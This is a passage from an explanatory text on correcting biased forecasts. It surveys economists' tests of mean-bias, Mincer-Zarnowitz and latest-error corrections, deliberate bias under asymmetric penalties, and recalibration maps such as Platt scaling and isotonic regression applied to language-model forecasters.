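| Aaa corporate bond yield | −22.5% | +12.5% | −6.7% |
| Baa corporate bond yield | −40.2% | −23.8% | −5.2% |

The mean-bias correction worsened the forecasts for 11 of the 12 macroeconomic series and improved them for all eight interest rates. Eva and Winkler also tried adding a multiple of the last known error. Across that correction and the three in the table, 37 of the 48 attempts to correct macroeconomic forecasts made them worse, while 27 of the 32 attempts to correct interest rate forecasts improved them.

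The mean-bias and Mincer-Zarnowitz corrections failed worst on forecasts of growth in the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. Estimation noise does not explain the mean-bias correction's failure. Even if the overseer had known the full sample's average error from the start, adding it to every forecast would have raised the squared error after the training period by 2.5%. A constant correction raises the squared error only if the actual bias is less than half the size of the correction or has the opposite sign. The bias of the early years must therefore have mostly disappeared or reversed later.

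The bias in interest rate forecasts lasted for decades, because rates kept falling and forecasters kept underestimating the fall even as they lowered their predictions. Lowering each new forecast by the average past overestimate would have improved accuracy year after year. This is the study's best evidence that an outsider can improve on experts using only their track record, but it comes from one long decline that affected all the rates together. Success on all eight rates is therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be, and the same correction would have made forecasts worse during a lasting rise in rates. The mean-bias correction also worsened the forecasts of all three spreads, perhaps because much of a bias shared by two rates cancels in the difference between them.

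The Mincer-Zarnowitz correction has to estimate a slope as well as a constant, and the extra estimate hurt its accuracy in the replay. With hindsight, the correction would have cut the squared error on the 10-year Treasury yield by 34%, slightly more than the mean-bias correction. In the replay, it cut the error by only 5%. On Aaa bonds, adding the slope turned a large reduction in error into an increase.

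#### The Covid episode

The revision correction for real GDP growth worked well after the financial crisis of 2008, when forecasters were slow to adjust. It then made little difference for about a decade. When the pandemic struck in 2020, forecasters cut their growth forecasts sharply. Because past cuts had been too small, the correction lowered the forecasts further. The economy then rebounded faster than even the raw forecasts implied. Eva and Winkler point out that the size of the shock alone would not have counted against the correction, since the raw and corrected forecasts could have missed by the same amount. The corrected forecasts were less accurate because the correction had moved them in the wrong direction.

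For consumer-price inflation, the same rule showed the opposite pattern. It would have made forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020, but improved them enough in 2021 and 2022, when forecasters were slow to recognize the surge in prices, to make them slightly better over the whole period. An overseer who evaluated the rule in 2019 would have rejected it shortly before it began to help.

#### Households and individual forecasters

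Eva and Winkler found much larger biases in household surveys. When they fitted the Mincer-Zarnowitz line to individual households' inflation forecasts, the corrected forecasts were nearly the same for every household. This cut the squared error by more than 60% in two separate surveys. A constant map discarded useful information about the manager's deliveries, but it worked well here because the differences between households' forecasts were almost all noise.

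The same correction failed badly on the household average. For one of the surveys, the Survey of Consumer Expectations, it would have cut the squared error by 36% with hindsight but raised it by 149% in the replay. That survey began only in 2013, so its record was short, and inflation rose sharply near the end of it.

Among professionals, the most dependable correction compared each forecaster's last forecast with the average. Forecasters who had been above the average tended to be too high again, and correcting for this improved individual forecasts in all 23 series, by 1% to 21%. An overseer with a single forecaster can't use this correction because she has no average to compare with.

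#### How many successes were luck?

In *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"* (Farmer, 2023), an economist's comments on the study, Farmer warns that with so many series and corrections, some of the apparent successes are almost certainly spurious. The macroeconomic results support this. Five of the 48 attempts, two of them on housing starts, produced a statistically significant improvement, and luck alone would be expected to produce two or three at the 5% level. Eva and Winkler themselves think such isolated successes are probably due to chance. An overseer who tries ten corrections on her own record and keeps the best one faces the same problem, and should test it on outcomes she didn't use to choose it.

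### Correcting less, and less often

One objection to these results is that nobody has to apply every correction in full. Croushore tested more cautious rules on the Survey of Professional Forecasters' year-ahead forecasts of GDP-deflator inflation, the series on which Eva and Winkler's mean-bias correction did worst. At each date from late 1980 to the end of 2018, he estimated the bias from the previous five or ten years and used it to correct the new forecast.

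He also tried making the correction only when a test found significant bias. The test, which Rossi and Sekhposyan published in 2016, sets a stricter threshold than an ordinary significance test because it checks many successive windows for bias. Finally, he tried halving the correction. The table gives the change in root-mean-squared error. The ranges cover three ways of handling revised data: using the latest figures available at each date, using figures that share one definition, and using only first releases.

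| Rule | Bias estimated from 5 years | Bias estimated from 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full correction every time | +6% to +13% | +17% to +25% |
| Full correction only after a significant test | +3% to +8% | −5% to −1% |
| Half correction every time | −4% to −1% | +3% to +7% |
| Half correction only after a significant test | −3% to 0% | −6% to −2% |

These percentages look smaller than Eva and Winkler's partly because Croushore takes the square root. A 25% increase in root-mean-squared error is a 56% increase in mean squared error, and a 6% cut in the first is a cut of about 12% in the second.

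Applying the full correction every time made the predictions worse in all six versions. Halving the correction helped in every comparison. Waiting for a statistically significant test result before correcting helped in ten of twelve comparisons, but slightly worsened the other two, both of which used half corrections and five-year windows. The best result, a 6% cut in error, came from halving the correction and waiting for the test, with ten-year windows and first releases. Neither that improvement (p = 0.15) nor any other was statistically significant. It was also the best of 24 variants, and an overseer in 1980 would not have known which to pick.

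Croushore chose one half arbitrarily, because searching for the best fraction would have required hindsight. His results are still enough to work out roughly what the best fraction was, because squared error is a quadratic function of the fraction applied, and its values at zero, one half and one determine the whole curve. For the rules that corrected every time, the best fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 with five-year windows and close to zero with ten-year windows. The ten-year average was probably a less noisy estimate of past bias, but most of that bias had gone by the time the correction was applied.

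Waiting for statistical significance before correcting a bias is a crude form of shrinkage. It sets the correction to zero when the estimated bias is small compared with its noise, which is also when the best correction is the smallest fraction of the estimate.

### Using the latest error

The corrections above mostly average errors over years. Liu and Vasnev use only the most recent error and add about half of it to the next forecast. They illustrate the method with Bates and Granger's 1969 average of two forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles for 1953. The average forecast was 21 too low in March and 20 too low in April. Adding half of March's error to April's forecast cuts April's error to 9.5. But in May the average forecast was 3 too high, and adding half of April's error makes it 13 too high. Over the year, the correction still cuts the mean squared error from 150 to 103, because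 consecutive errors tended to have the same sign.

Whether this works depends on ρ, the correlation between the error used for the correction and the error of the next forecast. If both errors average zero and have the same variance, adding a fraction k of the earlier error multiplies the expected squared error by

1 − 2kρ + k²

The best fraction is ρ itself. Adding one half helps only if ρ is above 0.25.

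Liu and Vasnev tested the method on average forecasts for the next quarter from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The following table shows how much adding half of an earlier error changed the root-mean-squared error, excluding 2020 to 2022. The data run from 1969 to 2025, except for consumer prices, which start in 1981.

| Series | Using last quarter's error as if already known | Using an estimate of that error | Using the latest published error |
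|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | −14% | −5% | +6% |
| Real GDP | −15% | +5% | +10% |
| Industrial production | −15% | +4% | +9% |
| Consumer-price inflation | 0% | +2% | +15% |

Liu and Vasnev call one half a robust starting point because of the results in the left-hand column. The gains are large and consistent for three of the four series, and the formula implies that ρ was about 0.5 for these and about 0.25 for inflation. The method does better than a long average here because it adjusts as a bias comes and goes and because it has no coefficient to estimate. When they estimated the fraction from past data instead, the results were usually no better.

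But those gains depend on an error that nobody could have calculated on the day of the forecast. The survey's participants submit their forecasts in the middle of a quarter, when the government has published only a first estimate for the previous quarter, so the current quarter's error, which the correction needs, is still unknown. If the overseer uses the latest error she could have calculated, ρ falls to about 0.1 or less for all four series, and adding half of that error makes the forecasts worse. The middle column shows the results of replacing the missing outcome with the forecasters' own estimate for the current quarter, which helps only with unemployment.

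This timing also explains how competent forecasters can make correlated errors. A surprise late in one quarter can cause errors in the forecasts for that quarter and the next, because the forecasters issued both before they knew about it. An overseer gains an advantage if she sees a new outcome after the forecast is issued and before she acts on it. If the model issues its predictions on Monday and the purchasing manager places orders on Thursday, three days of arrivals may give her information that the model lacked. With predictions about events a year away, she would rarely have an error recent enough to use.

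After a large shock, correcting for even recent errors can make forecasts worse. With the pandemic years included, the correction in the left-hand column raised the error of the unemployment forecasts by 16%, because it carried very large one-off errors forward into the next quarter.

### Why a bias seen in hindsight may be unusable

#### Rational learning about slow change

A forecaster can make errors in the same direction for decades without misusing any information. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) argues that this happens when forecasters are unsure about a series' long-run behaviour and start with fairly strong beliefs about it. Such beliefs take a very long time to fade.

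A forecaster can take decades to correct a wrong starting belief. Suppose a forecaster initially believes that interest rates will average 6% in the long run, as firmly as if 80 quarters of data supported it, but the true average is 3%. After ten years of rates averaging 3%, the forecaster's estimate is (80 × 6 + 40 × 3) / 120 = 5%. After 20 years it is 4.5%, and after 60 years it is still 3.75%. Anyone who later tests the record will find an obvious bias. But at the start, the forecaster considered an average of 9% just as likely as 3%, and the errors would then have had the opposite sign. No correction using the same data would have helped on average across all the futures the forecaster considered possible.

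As Eva and Winkler note, this is a plausible account of the interest-rate forecasts. Even so, once the errors had begun to accumulate, correcting for their average worked for years. An overseer who was less confident than the forecasters that rates would return to their old level would have been right to make that correction. But she would have been relying on her own view of where rates were heading, because she could not have learned from the past errors alone how quickly the forecasters would catch up.

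#### Biases that cancel over time

The inflation forecasts Croushore studied had almost no average bias over the full sample, because periods of predicting too high offset periods of predicting too low. The test for shorter windows found significant bias in many of them. He suggests that forecasters do well for a time, fail to notice a change in the economy, make a run of errors and then improve their methods. A run of errors may therefore be nearly over by the time it is long enough to be statistically significant.

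Such a bias is easier to correct if its sign depends on something the overseer can see at the time. The South Korean central bank's inflation forecasts one quarter and three quarters ahead leaned towards its target, tending to be too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. Tests that ignored the target found no significant bias at either horizon. An overseer always knows which side of the target inflation is on, so she could apply a different correction on each side without guessing when the bias will change sign. However, each correction would be based on fewer forecasts. The 36 forecasts one quarter ahead split into 23 below the target and 13 above it, and the 25 forecasts three quarters ahead split into 15 and 10.

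#### Too little data to tell

A short record can make a correction fail a replay even when the bias is real and lasting. Eva and Winkler accept that a replay is less likely to detect a stable bias than a test on the full sample.

Croushore's inflation forecasts have a root-mean-squared error of 0.79 points. If they contained a permanent bias of 0.2 points, an overseer would need about 120 independent quarterly errors, or 30 years of data, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With overlapping year-ahead forecasts, it would take much longer. Removing the bias would cut the squared error by about 6%, a useful improvement that would be almost impossible to demonstrate. A correction's lack of statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that it is useless.

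Eva and Winkler think changing biases more likely explain most of the failures. They argue that if small samples were the cause, the corrections should have done better on individual forecasts, which are far more numerous, but most of those forecasts did not improve consistently. This argument is weaker than it looks for mean bias, because all the forecasters in a given quarter face the same surprise, so a hundred forecasts may provide little more evidence than one. Their charts are more persuasive, because they show several corrections gaining in one episode and losing in another, whereas a correction for a stable but hard-to-detect bias should gain slowly throughout the record.

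They also tried fitting each correction to only the latest 40 quarters, which should help if the bias changes. In general it did not help, because the estimates became noisier.

#### Corrections that beat the forecasters

Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022) provide the strongest evidence that outsiders can do better. In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, they trained a machine-learning algorithm to improve the same survey's forecasts for four quarters ahead, using only data available before each survey's deadline. From 1995 to 2018, the algorithm's squared error was 15% lower than the median forecast's for inflation and 12% lower for GDP growth. In the last five years of that period, it was 37% lower for inflation and 18% lower for GDP growth.

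The algorithm started from the survey forecast and departed from it only when doing so had improved predictions in the training data. It could use hundreds of economic and financial series. Each quarter it reset how much history to use and how strongly to shrink each coefficient. On average, it gave the median forecast a weight of only 0.40 for inflation and 0.45 for growth, and based the rest of its prediction on public data.

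Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that forecasters rely too much on their own judgement, and they show how an algorithm can correct for that without seeing the private information behind the judgement. Suppose public data point to inflation of 2%, and the forecaster's private information points to 4%. The best forecast gives the private information a weight of 0.3, which makes it 2.6%, but the forecaster gives it 0.6 and predicts 3.2%. The algorithm learns from past cases to average the forecast with the public figure. The result is 0.5 × 3.2% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.6%, which includes the private information at its correct weight of 0.3.

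They also dispute the importance of statistical significance. They argue that someone who wants a low squared error should use whichever method has the lower one, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That is a good reply to anyone who would reject Croushore's 6% improvement only because of its p-value, but it doesn't address the worry that he found the improvement by comparing 24 variants.

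Their result is compatible with the failures of simpler corrections. When they reran the revision correction on its own, it also stopped being useful out of sample. The algorithm succeeded using a large body of public data, which an overseer with only a list of past forecasts and outcomes does not have. It also failed to predict the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, with errors about as large as the professionals', and the evaluation ended before the pandemic.

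### Deliberate bias

Some forecasters deliberately predict too high or too low because errors in the other direction are worse for them. Suppose the purchasing manager's model also predicts how many days each delivery will take. Its developer penalized it three times as heavily for each day of underestimation as for each day of overestimation.

To find the best prediction under this penalty, consider raising it by a small amount d. If the delivery takes longer than predicted, the penalty falls by 3d. If it takes less time, the penalty rises by d. Let F be the probability that the delivery takes less time than predicted. Raising the prediction pays as long as 3(1 − F) is greater than F, and the two sides balance when

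3(1 − F) = F, so F = 3/4

The best prediction is therefore the 75th percentile, the number of days that three in four deliveries will not exceed. In general, if the penalty is u for each day of under-prediction and v for each day of over-prediction, the best prediction is the value that the outcome stays below with probability u/(u + v).

If delivery times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 2, the model will predict about 11.35 days. A mean-bias test will show that its predictions are 1.35 days too high on average. This bias is not a mistake, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear as the model learns more. Deliberate bias is therefore a better target for correction than biases that forecasters are trying to remove.

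Whether the manager should correct the forecast depends on her costs. If she wants to minimize squared error, she should subtract 1.35 days, which reduces that error by 31%, from 5.82 to 4. If a late delivery costs her three times as much as an early one, she should use the raw forecast. If it costs her nine times as much, she should raise the forecast to the 90th percentile, about 12.6 days, even though this increases its bias.

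Deliberate bias is stable only while the penalties and the uncertainty stay the same. In this example, the bias is always 0.67 standard deviations. If better tracking data halve the standard deviation to one day, the bias falls to 0.67 days. Subtracting the old 1.35 days then makes the forecasts too low by as much as they would be too high without the correction. If uncertainty falls further, the old correction makes the forecasts less accurate than no correction would.

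Economists have found signs of such bias in official forecasts. Capistrán (2008), for example, concluded from the Federal Reserve staff's record that the Fed treated overestimates of inflation as less harmful than underestimates. An average error alone can't show whether the bias is deliberate, because slow learning can produce the same error. To find out, the manager can ask the developer what penalty it used, or check whether about three-quarters of deliveries take less time than predicted. She can also compare overseas shipments with domestic ones. If the bias is deliberate, it should be larger for overseas shipments, because their delivery times vary more.

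## Choosing and fitting a correction for probabilities

Most of the economists' corrections add a constant to the forecast. This works badly for probabilities, because adding 10 points to a forecast of 95% gives 105%. Most maps for probabilities therefore work on the odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, since the event is four times as likely to happen as not. The natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds, is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and has no upper or lower limit:

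log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

An overseer can multiply the log-odds by any number or add any number to them, and the result converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%.

### Four maps, from rigid to flexible

#### Temperature scaling

The most rigid map multiplies the log-odds by a single number:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds

If a is greater than 1, the map pushes forecasts away from 50%, which helps when the forecaster is too cautious. If a is less than 1, it pulls them towards 50%, which helps when the forecaster is overconfident. Engineers usually divide by a "temperature" T instead of multiplying by a, so T = 1/a.

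Suppose the overseer sets the exponent a to the square root of 3, about 1.73. The odds for an 80% forecast rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1 (4 to the power 1.73), a probability of about 92%. If events given an 80% forecast happen 90% of the time, the correction lowers the excess Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and frequency, from 0.010 to 0.0003. If they happen 80% of the time, the correction raises the excess score from 0 to about 0.014. The correction helps only if they happen more than about 86% of the time, the midpoint between 80% and 92%.

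Temperature scaling leaves a 50% forecast at 50% and never moves a forecast from one side of 50% to the other, so it can't correct a general lean towards yes or no.

#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, adds a second number:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The intercept b moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. The overseer fits the map by choosing the a and b that give the lowest log loss on her record. This is an ordinary logistic regression with the raw log-odds as its only predictor. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so she first has to replace it with something like 1% or 99%.

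If a is positive, temperature and Platt scaling both preserve the ranking of the forecasts and keep different forecasts different. If a is close to zero, all the corrected forecasts will be nearly equal. If a is negative, the map reverses the ranking, and the overseer should suspect a short record or a mislabelled outcome before she believes the result.

#### Platt scaling with an offset for each source

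A forecaster may lean one way on one kind of question and the other way on another, but fitting a separate Platt map to each kind takes a lot of outcomes. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a compromise for a language-model system that answers questions from nine sources, including prediction markets, share prices and economic statistics. All the sources share a slope and an intercept, and each source s also gets its own offset, δ_s:

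corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b + δ_s

The fit minimizes the log loss plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared offsets, which pulls the offsets towards zero. This shrinkage affects sources with few outcomes the most. Murphy set λ to 1. With that value, if the fit sums the log loss over all cases, a source with 10 outcomes at around 80% gets a little under half of the offset that would best fit its own outcomes, and a source with 100 outcomes gets about nine-tenths of it.

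The offsets preserve the ranking within each source but can reorder cases from different sources, as separate maps for domestic and overseas suppliers would. They also move all of a source's forecasts in one direction, so they correct only one kind of error. Murphy notes that the system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. Overconfident forecasts need to move towards 50% from both sides, so an offset can correct overconfidence only if most of the source's forecasts lie on the same side of 50%. Otherwise the source needs its own slope.

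#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, the method that produces staircase-shaped maps, works by merging neighbouring forecasts whose frequencies are out of order. Suppose the purchasing manager has a record of 100 deliveries at four different forecasts:

1. She lists the frequencies in order of the forecast. Of the deliveries at 50%, 8 out of 20 (40%) arrived on time. At 60% it was 6 out of 10 (60%), at 70% it was 15 out of 30 (50%), and at 80% it was 28 out of 40 (70%).
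2. She looks for a fall. The deliveries at 70% arrived on time less often than those at 60%.
3. She merges the two groups and uses their joint frequency, 21 out of 40, or 52.5%.
4. She repeats this until no falls remain. The finished map reads 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% as 40%, 52.5%, 52.5% and 70%.

The method can correct any distortion that leaves the forecasts in the right order, including ones that temperature and Platt scaling miss, such as when a model is accurate up to 70% and overconfident above that. However, it gives some different forecasts the same corrected probability, and it can set the lowest forecasts to exactly 0% if none of those events happened, or the highest to exactly 100% if all of them did.

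| Map | Numbers to fit | What it can repair | Does it merge cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Forecasts too close to 50% or too far from it | No |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The same, plus a lean towards yes or no | No |
| Platt scaling with offsets | 2, plus 1 per source | The same, plus leans that differ by source | Not within a source |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step | Any distortion that keeps the right order | Yes |

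### How much data each map needs

Every number the overseer fits brings in sampling noise. In a table of past frequencies with k entries and n cases, each entry rests on about n/k cases. Its average squared error is therefore m(1 − m) × k/n, where m is the true frequency. Averaged over the table, this gives

noise cost ≈ k × average of m(1 − m) / n

Each fitted number, whether a slope or an intercept, adds roughly the same amount to the Brier score. Since m(1 − m) is never more than 0.25, fitting two numbers to 100 outcomes adds about 0.005 or less. The overseer can compare this increase with how much the map could lower the score.

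The manager's earlier record of 600 deliveries shows how the balance changes. It has 200 deliveries at each of three predicted chances of arriving on time, 95%, 80% and 60%, and 90%, 65% and 50% of them did so, respectively. For each type of map, the table shows the best one in hindsight, then the average improvement in Brier score on new deliveries of the same kind if she had fitted the map to 60 deliveries or to 600. It also includes the fixed stretch by the square root of 3.

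| Map | Reads 95%, 80%, 60% as | Brier score with hindsight | Improvement, fitted to 60 | Improvement, fitted to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 80%, 60% | 0.201 | – | – |
| Fixed stretch (a = 1.73) | 99%, 92%, 67% | 0.225 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Temperature (a = 0.63) | 87%, 71%, 56% | 0.192 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Platt (a = 0.85, b = −0.42) | 89%, 68%, 48% | 0.190 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Isotonic | 90%, 65%, 50% | 0.189 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

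With 60 deliveries, the one-number map does best, even though it can't move the 60% forecasts all the way down to 50%. With 600, Platt scaling and isotonic regression do equally well. This example favors isotonic regression because the model uses only three different probabilities. If the model used dozens, isotonic regression would have many more steps to fit. The fixed stretch needs no data, but it makes these forecasts much worse because the model is already overconfident and the stretch increases its overconfidence.

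The evidence for a correction depends as much on where the forecasts lie as on how many there are. An overseer may want to know whether a model's forecasts are accurate as they stand or need the full stretch by the square root of 3. For forecasts of 80%, she has to distinguish a frequency of 80% from one of 92%, and about 75 outcomes give her an 80% chance of doing so at the 5% significance level. For forecasts of 60%, she has to distinguish 60% from 67%, which takes about 390 outcomes for the same chance. Even a long record of forecasts near 50% therefore contains little evidence about whether to stretch them.

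### A fixed stretch that helped one forecaster and hurt another

An overseer without a record could still correct a model if all language models erred in the same direction. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIA Forecaster* that they do. Language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", they write, probably because of the way developers train them on human feedback. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses OpenAI's o3 model and a news search to make several separate forecasts for each question. A supervising agent runs further searches to settle disagreements between the forecasts. The last step multiplies the log-odds by the square root of 3.

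They tested this on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and data series. The stretch cut the Brier score by 5.6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. (They call the step Platt scaling, but without an intercept it is the one-number map.) They took the multiplier from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts, to avoid fitting it to the benchmark. In hindsight, the best multiplier would have been 2.27.

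Alur and colleagues also fitted maps to the outcomes, correcting each question with a map fitted to all the others. Platt scaling reached 0.1071, barely better than the fixed stretch. Isotonic regression reached 0.1097, and a straight line fitted to the probabilities reached 0.1119. Fitting a dozen extra numbers to 498 outcomes would worsen the score by about 0.0026, the gap between isotonic regression and Platt scaling, so noise in the isotonic steps could account for it.

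Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The stretch hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and it can only slightly improve forecasts that are already confident and correct. Moving a correct forecast from 97% to 99.8% reduces its squared error by less than 0.001.

The evidence that hedging is the cause is weaker than the evidence for the gain. One quoted example of hedging is a forecast of 60% that a bond index would rise within a month, which it did. But the model had put the historical frequency at about 61%, so 60% may have been reasonable. In a more convincing example, the model calculated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

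A comparison with people also counts against the explanation. Alur and colleagues applied the same map to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The best multiplier for them was 1.72, almost exactly the square root of 3. Their medians were too cautious as well, although nobody had trained them to hedge as developers train a language model. Much of the gain may come from something both sets of forecasts share, such as the questions or the way several opinions were combined.

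A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same stretch to forecasts by GPT-5.1 on newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether this change was statistically significant, but the stretch clearly produced no gain like the earlier one. Both studies came from Bridgewater's laboratory, and Alur worked on both.

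| | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecast that received the stretch | Combined from several runs | Single run |
| Questions | 498, from the July 2024 set | 1,587, released May to July 2026 |
| Weight of prediction-market questions | 15% | 50% |
| Brier score before the stretch | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after the stretch | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

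#### What could explain the reversal

The difference between single and combined forecasts is the most promising explanation. Yuan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 ten times on each question, and the average of the ten runs scored 0.1417, an improvement of 0.0100 over a single run. Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between them, so that variance must have been about 0.0100 / 0.9 = 0.011. This means a single run typically differed from the model's average for the question by about 10 points. If a run gives 80% partly by chance, it is overconfident to that extent, and stretching the forecast increases the error. Near 50%, multiplying the log-odds by the square root of 3 triples the variance of the noise.

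The AIA system had removed much of this noise before the stretch. An average of several forecasts is also often too cautious even when each one is sound, for reasons covered in the later discussion of combining forecasts. A direct test would stretch both the single runs and the ten-run average on the same questions, but neither study reports one.

The questions may also have differed in difficulty. GPT-5.1's higher Brier score suggests that its questions were harder for it. Stretching the probabilities makes them less accurate on hard questions if the model is overconfident on them, as models were in Michael and colleagues' tests. However, much of the difference in scores could come from noise in single runs and from the different weighting of the two kinds of question.

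GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. Its prompt included a request for a well-calibrated forecast and a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. If the warning had made its forecasts more cautious, the stretch should have helped more, so the prompt is an unlikely cause unless it improved the model's calibration.

Leaked answers could have inflated the earlier gain. Both studies asked about events that had already happened, and a search engine can return pages updated after the supposed forecast date. A model that has seen a hint of the answer is right more often than its stated probability implies, so it looks too cautious. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information, and they blocked the worst sites. Leaks on that scale might have contributed to the gain but probably can't account for all of it.

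The results give an overseer no good reason to stretch a model's forecasts before she has seen any outcomes. If she has outcomes for a few dozen forecasts at confident levels such as 80% or 90%, she can at least check whether the events happen more or less often than forecast. She should check forecasts produced in the same way as the ones she will use, because a multiplier fitted to ten-run averages is not evidence about single runs.

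### Maps fitted to outcomes from the same domain

Fitted maps can help much more when the raw forecasts are badly off and the outcomes used to fit the maps come from the same kind of case. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis with results from related experiments and asked how likely a direct test was to have supported the hypothesis. The hypotheses covered three domains: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells depend on, and which genetic variants are linked to which traits. Each domain had 2,000 test cases, chosen so that half of the hypotheses were true.

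They tested four untrained forecasters: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, and the open model Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. They also trained three versions of Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities on this task and called them Ibis0. For each model and domain, they fitted a Platt map to a random half of the cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows averages over the three domains. The calibration error is a smoothed measure related to the ECE.

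| Model | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, corrected | Brier score, raw | Brier score, corrected | AUC, raw | AUC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.310 | 0.060 | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.270 | 0.028 | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
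| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

All four untrained models scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored, although they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Fitting two numbers per domain corrected most of this. The calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 for the untrained models and 1.3 to 3.1 for the trained ones, which had less error to correct. AUC changed slightly, but only because each half of the cases had its own map, so a case from one half could move above a case from the other in the ranking.

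The untrained models' probabilities were too low on average, perhaps because most such hypotheses would be false in a less artificial sample. This error differs from the hedging that Alur and colleagues describe, and a fixed stretch away from 50% would not have corrected it, since it would have pushed the low forecasts even lower. The intercept did correct it, but also tied the map to a sample in which half of the hypotheses are true, which becomes a problem when that proportion changes (see the next section).

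The effect of the correction varied by domain, even for one model. For Claude Opus 5, it cut the Brier score from 0.338 to 0.223 on drug effects and from 0.292 to 0.179 on gene dependency, but only from 0.202 to 0.197 on genetic variants, where the raw forecasts were already fairly well calibrated. A single map for all three domains would have been a compromise between them.

By the rough rule above, the error from fitting two numbers to 40 outcomes adds about 0.01 to the Brier score. Correcting GPT-5.6 Sol improved the score by about 0.08, so an overseer would not have needed 1,000 outcomes to benefit. For the trained Ibis0 with reasoning, correction improved the score by only 0.0007 even with 1,000 outcomes for each fit, and a few hundred would probably not have been enough for any improvement.

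Some models still forecast better than others after correction. The corrected GPT-5.6 Sol matched Ibis0 with reasoning, but the Ibis0 classifier stayed well ahead of both because it ranked the hypotheses better. The worst case was Qwen3 without reasoning on drug effects. Correction removed a large error there, but the corrected forecasts scored 0.245 and were hardly more useful than forecasting 50% every time.

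#### When fitted maps gain little

Murphy reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a flat 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Around an index of 70, one point corresponds to about 0.006 on the Brier score. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the score by 0.72 points when the system could see the market price or other crowd forecast, and by 1.48 points when it could not. Adding an offset for each source increased these gains to 0.98 and 1.80 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, he found no overall gain distinguishable from chance.

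He suggests that a model's predictions need less correction when it has a crowd forecast, because the forecast is already a good starting point. The same reasoning would apply if the model has access to bookmakers' odds or a supplier's published record of delays.

Even the small gains may be overstated because of how the test divided the data. The evaluation produced 791 outcomes from 355 distinct questions, since many questions had several dates. For example, a question might be whether a share price will be above its present level after 7, 30 and 90 days. If the price jumps in the first week, all three answers will probably be yes. Murphy left out one forecast at a time and fitted the map to the others, so the fit could include the 7-day and 90-day outcomes when it corrected the 30-day forecast. He warns that the results therefore do not show how well the map would work on unseen questions.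 This flaw favours the correction, which still produced no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The purchasing manager has the same problem if 30 of her deliveries came on one delayed ship. She should put all 30 in either the data for fitting the map or the data for testing it. When she estimates how much error noise adds to the fitted map, she should also count them as closer to one outcome than to 30.

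### Errors that these maps cannot repair

All four maps assign the same corrected probability to cases with the same raw forecast, and models often give many cases the same forecast. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, each model that wrote out its probabilities used fewer than 100 different values in 13,056 forecasts.

#### Forecasts that contradict each other

A model may give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because every win by five points is also a win by one. Yuan and colleagues use this example to show how a model can contradict itself when it answers each question separately. A strictly increasing map keeps the 50% above the 40%, so it can't remove the contradiction. Stretching by the square root of 3 makes the contradiction worse, because it lowers the 40% to 33% and leaves the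 50% unchanged.

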